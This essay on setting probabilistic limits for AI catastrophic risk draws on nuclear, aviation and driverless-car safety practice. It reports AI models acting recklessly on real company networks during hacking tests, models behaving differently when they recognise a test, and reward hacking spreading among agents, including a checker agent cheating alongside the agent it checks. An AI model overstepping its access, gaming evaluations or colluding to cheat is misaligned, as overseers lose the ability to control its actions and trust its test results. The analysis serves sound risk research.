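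Engineers do derive some targets during a safety analysis. The designers of the pressure vessel described earlier calculated how reliable its shutdown system had to be, and aviation officials arrived at one in a billion by dividing up a larger allowance. DeepMind could reasonably work out how robust a filter must be in the same way. But these engineering targets were derived from a limit on harm, which DeepMind did not have. The lack of that limit matters more than the order in which the documents were written.

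Anthropic's current policy is closer to the engineers' order, because it sets out a claim about likelihood before the evidence. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become "significantly more likely" to cause catastrophic harm. An engineer would still want to know how much "significantly" is. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and concedes that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's.

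### Who decides how much risk to accept

Like Starr, Khlaaf and Myers West would let the public decide how much risk to bear, and defenders of capability thresholds mostly don't dispute that. Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to set risk thresholds, and want companies to experiment with such thresholds in the meantime. They point out that a company already accepts some risk whenever it releases a model, whether or not it states a number. Khlaaf and Myers West admit that agreeing on a tolerance can take years or decades, and the decision would remain unmade during that time.

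Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy to separate what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it will not commit to doing the latter alone. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

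The argument has some force, but it also lets a company justify its own risk by pointing to everyone else's. Koessler and colleagues had warned in 2024 that each developer might behave recklessly partly because it expected its competitors to. If five companies each add 1 in 100,000 to the chance of a disaster, each can truthfully say that most of the danger comes from the others. A regulator could divide a total risk allowance among AI developers, as aviation officials did among failure conditions, but no developer can set the others' shares.

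Under the current policy, Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. Anthropic writes that third parties would ideally judge such arguments for all leading developers, which puts it closer to Khlaaf and Myers West on who should decide than its own procedures suggest.

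Outside reviewers can check the estimates, though so far on the company's terms. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact their review, although it removed nothing. For METR's November review, Anthropic could redact only non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. Better access makes the estimate more trustworthy, but it gives METR no more authority than Anthropic has to decide what risk the public should bear.

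On 30 November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). In the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei argued that the size of the risk depends on what developers and governments choose to do. The pause shows that a company can delay releases without a binding promise to do so. But the public has to rely on the company's judgement about when to stop and resume, an arrangement that Khlaaf and Myers West oppose.

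### Are the dangers speculative?

Khlaaf and Myers West also dismiss catastrophic capabilities as speculative. They say that developers use these capabilities, along with talk of an arms race with China, as a pretext for discarding the safety thresholds set in the nuclear era. The charge of speculation is now hard to sustain in cybersecurity. Anthropic restricted access to its model Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because of its hacking ability. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the model could automatically identify severe software vulnerabilities, and that Anthropic considered it a bigger leap than the more capable model it was using internally by August.

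During cybersecurity tests in 2026, models from several developers got into the systems of real companies. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all acknowledged such incidents. A capability is no longer hypothetical once a model has used it on an outside company, even by accident. Claims that AI could help kill thousands of people or escape human control for good need separate evidence.

But the same incidents support the engineers on another point. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic said a misconfiguration had connected the test environment to the internet, although it had told its models they were in a simulation. Any hazard analysis of a hacking test should include the possibility that the test is not properly isolated. Anthropic also blamed the models for discounting signs that their surroundings were real and pursuing their tasks recklessly. So the accidents required both a capable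 model that behaved badly and an ordinary mistake in the system around it, and a capability test could have warned only about the model.

*Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar gap. Bioweapon filters are the main safeguard that Anthropic's weapons threshold calls for, but they were off for contractors' exchanges with its models for 11 months. Anthropic had correctly identified a capability that needed protection but failed to keep the protection on everywhere, which is the kind of failure safety engineers spend much of their time on.

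### How developers state the risk

When it rewrote its policy, Anthropic promised reports that would "quantify risk" across its released models, but it has given the overall results in words. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) put the risk of harmful autonomous action by Mythos Preview at "very low, but higher than for previous models". SC Media reports that the company raised its rating for that kind of risk to "low" in August, citing the test incidents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published that month, bases its argument on claims that one problem is "very unlikely" and that harm from another is "somewhat likely to be mitigated".

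These words can show that the company thinks risk is rising, but nobody can compare "low" with a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year until it has a number. The April update does contain one number. It gives priority to model actions that could cause a very large increase in the likelihood of major harm, such as raising the chance of a global catastrophe by half or more. But that could mean a rise from 2 to 3 in a million, or from 10 to 15 percent. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues recommend stating increases in absolute terms, noting that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than the same percentage rise in deaths from sharks.

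Other developers are no more precise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest at 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that adopted the best practice among the twelve for each criterion would score 54 percent. No company expressed its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, and almost none scored anything for seeking outside guidance or public input on that tolerance.

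The scores need some caution because Stelling and colleagues graded what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and many of the grades involved judgement. Their ideal also assumes that AI companies should manage risk much as nuclear operators do, which is part of what the two sides disagree about. The finding that probabilities are missing is simpler, and readers can check it without accepting the scoring system. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often depart from established risk management and may undermine it.

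### Whether anyone has set a number

Two sets of rules now give these frameworks legal weight. In the European Union, a developer can show that it complies with the AI Act by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and may add estimates of risk. They must also justify how they use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable. Each company therefore still chooses which risks to accept, but must explain its choice to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation.

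SB 53 and some company policies do contain numbers for severity. The table compares them with the British nuclear limit for accidents. The OpenAI and xAI figures come from the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed.

| Rule or policy | Harm | Highest allowed probability |
|---|---|---|
| British nuclear regulator | 100 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| California's SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | None stated |
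| xAI | More than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage | None stated |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | None stated |

Neither the EU Code nor SB 53 sets a maximum probability for harm from a general-purpose model, and Anthropic did not add one when it rewrote its policy in 2026. The AI Act does have a numerical trigger, but it is based on the amount of computation used in training (10²⁵ operations). Koessler and colleagues consider it suitable only for picking out models that need a closer look.

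Borrowing a probability from another industry wouldn't settle the matter either. Koessler and colleagues found that limits for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion per year across other industries and countries.

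## Whether the probability of harm from AI can be estimated

Khlaaf seems to want AI developers to supply numbers that she has said nobody can produce. In 2023, she wrote that AI failures "cannot be quantified as they have been for control and instrumentation systems" and called estimating their probability an open problem. In 2025, she and Myers West faulted developers' frameworks for lacking quantified thresholds.

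The two positions are compatible if society sets the limit first, and nobody uses a system where lives depend on it until its developer can show that it meets the limit. Difficulty in measuring the risk is then a reason to keep the system out of such uses rather than to drop the limit. This is an interpretation that Khlaaf doesn't state herself, but she and Myers West write that general-purpose models are "no exception" to the thresholds that other safety-critical systems must meet.

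The rule's drawback is that it treats an unproven system like a dangerous one. A clinic with no dermatologist might catch more cancers with an unproven classifier than with nothing, but the rule would forbid the classifier. How much the rule would exclude depends on what developers can prove.

### What testing can prove

Suppose a system fails with probability p each time it is used. The chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident in a limit, testers find the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5 percent chance of happening:

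(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 3,000 trials without a failure, engineers can be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses. The shutdown system on the pressure vessel, which is allowed to fail once in 2,000 uses, would need about 6,000 failure-free trials. If it failed once during testing, the total would rise to about 9,500. Aviation's limit of one failure per billion hours would require 3 billion failure-free hours, or about 342,000 years.

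In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli looked for ways to measure very low rates of software failure. They considered a program with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure. They also asked whether engineers could fix bugs as they found them and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. Using data from an earlier experiment, they calculated that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs from one program to reach the target failure rate, and that the last bug would take about 340,000 years to appear.

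Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion the same year in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If engineers know only that a program has run for some period without failure, the chance that it will run that long again without failure is only about even. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) point out in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that, by this reasoning, even 115,000 years without failure would give only roughly even odds of meeting the aviation limit. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard that defines SILs recommends statistical testing but recognises that very high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

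Engineers can accept aircraft software that testing alone could not justify because they have other evidence about it. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that prior confidence in a design reduces the testing it needs. Suppose reviewers are 90 percent sure that a program has no dangerous faults. About 80 trials without a failure would then bring the estimated chance of failure on the next use below 1 in 2,000, even under the worst-case assumption about how often a faulty program fails. Reviewers with no prior opinion would need about 2,000 trials to reach the same estimate. Reviewers of conventional software can base their initial confidence on its design and code, but the design of a learned model reveals much less about its behaviour.

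AI is easier to test quickly than a flight computer, because a developer can run thousands of copies of a chatbot at once. Butler and Finelli accept that testers can measure very low failure rates in a system that receives inputs slowly in service but can be tested quickly. Three million test conversations without a failure would support a limit of one failure in a million conversations. It is harder to make the test conversations resemble real ones and to recognise a harmful answer when it appears.

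### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars are a favourable case for testing because they do one job, people can see their crashes, and ordinary driving supplies the trials. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the American research organisation RAND calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show they were no deadlier than human drivers. The United States then had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

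Waymo has now covered about that distance. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles and found 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The comparison is strong evidence about injuries because they are common enough to count, but it is weaker evidence about deaths, which are much rarer. Waymo also updates its software, so different versions drove those miles, and using the early miles as evidence for the latest version requires an argument that the updates made nothing worse.

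On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways. Several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, then paused driverless freeway rides across the country while continuing on city streets. Millions of safe miles in ordinary traffic are little evidence of how the cars will behave on a closed freeway. The episode also shows why an operational design domain is useful, since Waymo and the state could withdraw the cars from the conditions in doubt without stopping the whole service.

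Khlaaf and Myers West reject human performance as a standard, and the freeway incidents give their objection some force, since a lower average crash rate doesn't rule out a new kind of mistake. But a limit needs some basis, and Starr, whom they admire, used risks that people already accepted. According to Khlaaf and Myers West, he proposed capping the risk from nuclear power at the "risks of routine living", about 1 in 10,000 a year for each person. Human driving is a reasonable starting point for the limit on cars, provided regulators also look for mistakes no human driver would make.

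### Why general-purpose models are harder to test

The testing formula assumes that the trials resemble real use and that one result doesn't affect another. Misuse undermines the first assumption. Suppose one phrasing in a million gets a dangerous answer past a model's filters. Testers who try 100,000 phrasings at random have about a 90 percent chance of missing it. An attacker doesn't choose at random, and once somebody finds the phrasing, others can copy it. The filters could then fail almost every time for those people, even though the model hasn't changed.

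Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test. If a model recognised nine tests in ten and behaved better in those, only 600 of 6,000 clean trials would be informative about its ordinary behaviour. The limit that testers could support would weaken from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200, and they might not know it. A test can also make a model look worse than it would be in ordinary use. In the 2026 hacking tests, Anthropic's models acted recklessly on real networks after being told that they were in a simulation.

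Failures are often linked as well. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (2026), Vaid studied cheating in networks of 256 AI agents. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, against 2 percent of the rest. Imagine that a company has one agent do a task and a second agent check it, and that each cheats 2 percent of the time when the other is honest. An analyst who assumed independence would multiply the two rates:

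0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 0.04 percent

But if the second agent sees the first cheat and responds as Vaid's agents did, the chance that both cheat is 22 times as high:

0.02 × 0.44 = 0.0088, or 0.88 percent

Software engineers faced this problem long before AI agents. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson collected 27 versions of the same program and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Engineers rely on independence to claim very low failure rates without very long tests. If three programs vote on each answer and each is independently wrong once in a million runs, the majority should be wrong only about three times in a trillion. Testing the programs one at a time cannot confirm that figure, because it doesn't show how often they are wrong together. Copies of one AI model share their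 training, so there is even less reason to expect them to fail independently.

### The case for estimating anyway

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting the nuclear industry's method to general-purpose AI models. Assessors go through a model's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and trace how each could lead to harm in society. They then place the likelihood and severity of each harm in broad bands, typically a factor of ten wide, and record their evidence and assumptions.

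Wisakanto and colleagues acknowledge how much this differs from the nuclear original. An analyst cannot divide a modern AI model into parts with known failure rates, the way one can divide a power grid into generators, lines and breakers. The model may also fail in a way that no analyst anticipated. They argue that a structured estimate is still better than the selective tests and unstated assumptions it would replace.

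Broad bands help assessors avoid false precision, but the uncertainty grows quickly when an estimate combines several steps. If an attack requires four steps, and the assessor knows the probability of each only to within a factor of ten, the result could span a factor of 10,000. The range might run from 1 in 10,000 a year, which most regulators would reject for a mass-casualty accident, to 1 in 100 million, which few would worry about.

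Other researchers have tried to narrow the gap by asking experts. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray et al., 2025) describes a pilot in which experts used results from Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, to estimate probabilities in a cyberattack. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo et al., 2025) proposes sorting models into tiers by quantified risk. This work could link capability thresholds to limits on harm.

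*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3 percent, rising to 1.5 percent if AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. With safeguards on AI models and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, that second figure fell to 0.4 percent.

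On those figures, the AI capability adds 1.2 percentage points to the annual risk, or about 1 in 83. The British nuclear regulator's limit for an accident that kills 100 or more people is 1 in 100,000 a year, so the added risk is 1,200 times as high. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because the nuclear limit covers a single site and the experts were considering the whole world. But even if the experts had overestimated the increase a hundredfold, it would still be 12 times the limit, so an estimate this far above the limit can settle a decision even if it is very rough.

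Medians hide a lot of disagreement, though. In an earlier tournament run by the same institute, 80 experts and 89 forecasters with strong records spent months arguing about threats to humanity, with prizes for accuracy and persuasion. The median expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median forecaster gave it 0.38 percent. The discussion did little to narrow the gap. A regulator whose limit fell between those two numbers would have to decide which group to believe, with no record of past extinctions to test the estimates against.

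The 1975 reactor study is the best precedent for going ahead despite such doubts. Its analysts put the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. A review group under the physicist Harold Lewis reported in 1978 that it could not tell whether the figure was too high or too low, but was certain that the study had understated the uncertainty. The group nevertheless thought the method sound and wanted the regulator, the NRC, to use it more. In 1995 the NRC adopted a policy of using probabilistic assessment throughout its work.

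The method survived largely because it helped show which accidents deserved attention, even when the overall risk estimates were doubtful. AI assessors could hope for the same benefit. However, nuclear analysts have since spent decades collecting data on pumps and valves that changed little, while AI developers replace their models within months. Experience with one model may not apply to its successor, and assessors may never have a good estimate of how many people are attempting an attack.

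### Doubts from within safety engineering

Leveson, whose work Dobbe draws on, thinks probability is often the wrong way to describe safety. In *Engineering a Safer World*, she argues that chains of failure probabilities leave out many causes of accidents, including design errors, bad management and parts that each work as intended but interact badly.

The 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India illustrates Leveson's point. The chemical plant had a refrigeration unit, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare tower to burn it off. An analyst who multiplied the chances of each being unavailable would have calculated a tiny probability that all three would be unavailable at once. On the night of the leak, none of them was ready to work. Leveson traces this to a common cause, the deterioration of a plant whose owners were under financial pressure. Commercial pressure could similarly weaken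 several of an AI developer's safeguards at once, and a test of the model would not reveal it.

Leveson's criticism is a strong objection to trusting a final number, but people still need to compare risks. Whoever chooses which safeguard to pay for first will use a rough idea of likelihood, whether or not they write it down. The criticism is most useful as a list of what estimates tend to omit.

Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to design the system so that little depends on the AI. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they complain that attention has shifted from the "safe use of AI" to "safe AI", which they think is backwards. They would surround the AI component with simpler parts that engineers can check by conventional means and that intervene when the AI does something dangerous.

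Suppose an AI system ran the chemical plant with the pressure vessel, and engineers left the old shutdown system in place, with its own sensor and no AI in it. They would still need a rough idea of how often the AI would let the pressure rise dangerously. If that happened once a year rather than once every ten years, the shutdown system could fail at most once in every 20,000 times it was needed, instead of once in 2,000, raising the requirement from SIL 3 to SIL 4. But the engineers could measure that frequency within a few years, without having to explain why the AI behaved as it did.

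The approach works when a simple device can recognise danger, as a pressure sensor can. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that general guards of this kind cannot assure general-purpose AI. No simple rule separates a helpful answer about viruses from a dangerous one, so developers use other AI models as filters, which again raises the problem of linked failures. The approach is more promising for agents, because a conventional barrier can keep an agent off the internet without interpreting what it is doing.

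### Whether ALARP can do without a probability

Feakins and colleagues suggest applying ALARP to catastrophic risks from AI. The attraction is that a developer would have to keep reducing the risk even if nobody could agree on a maximum. But a cost-benefit calculation under ALARP also needs a probability. Take a disaster that would kill a million people, and a safeguard that would halve its likelihood. With £2 million for each death prevented and a disproportion factor of ten, the most that a developer would have to spend each year depends on the starting estimate:

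| Yearly chance of the disaster | Expected deaths prevented each year | Most the developer must spend each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 500 | £10 billion |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5 | £100 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.5 | £10 million |

If experts disagree across that whole range, a developer cannot use the calculation to decide whether a £1 billion safeguard is worth buying. But a £5 million safeguard is worth buying at every probability in the table, and to justify refusing it the developer would have to argue that the true probability was below 1 in 2 million. Checking that a hacking test has no connection to the internet, or that a bioweapon filter is switched on for contractors, would probably cost far less than £5 million.

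British inspectors usually rely on good practice rather than a calculation. That could work for AI too, although AI companies have written much of what counts as good practice in their own industry. Even a company that took every reasonable precaution could leave a risk that the public would refuse. The nuclear system has an upper limit for that case, but a regulator can't apply it without some estimate of the probability of harm.
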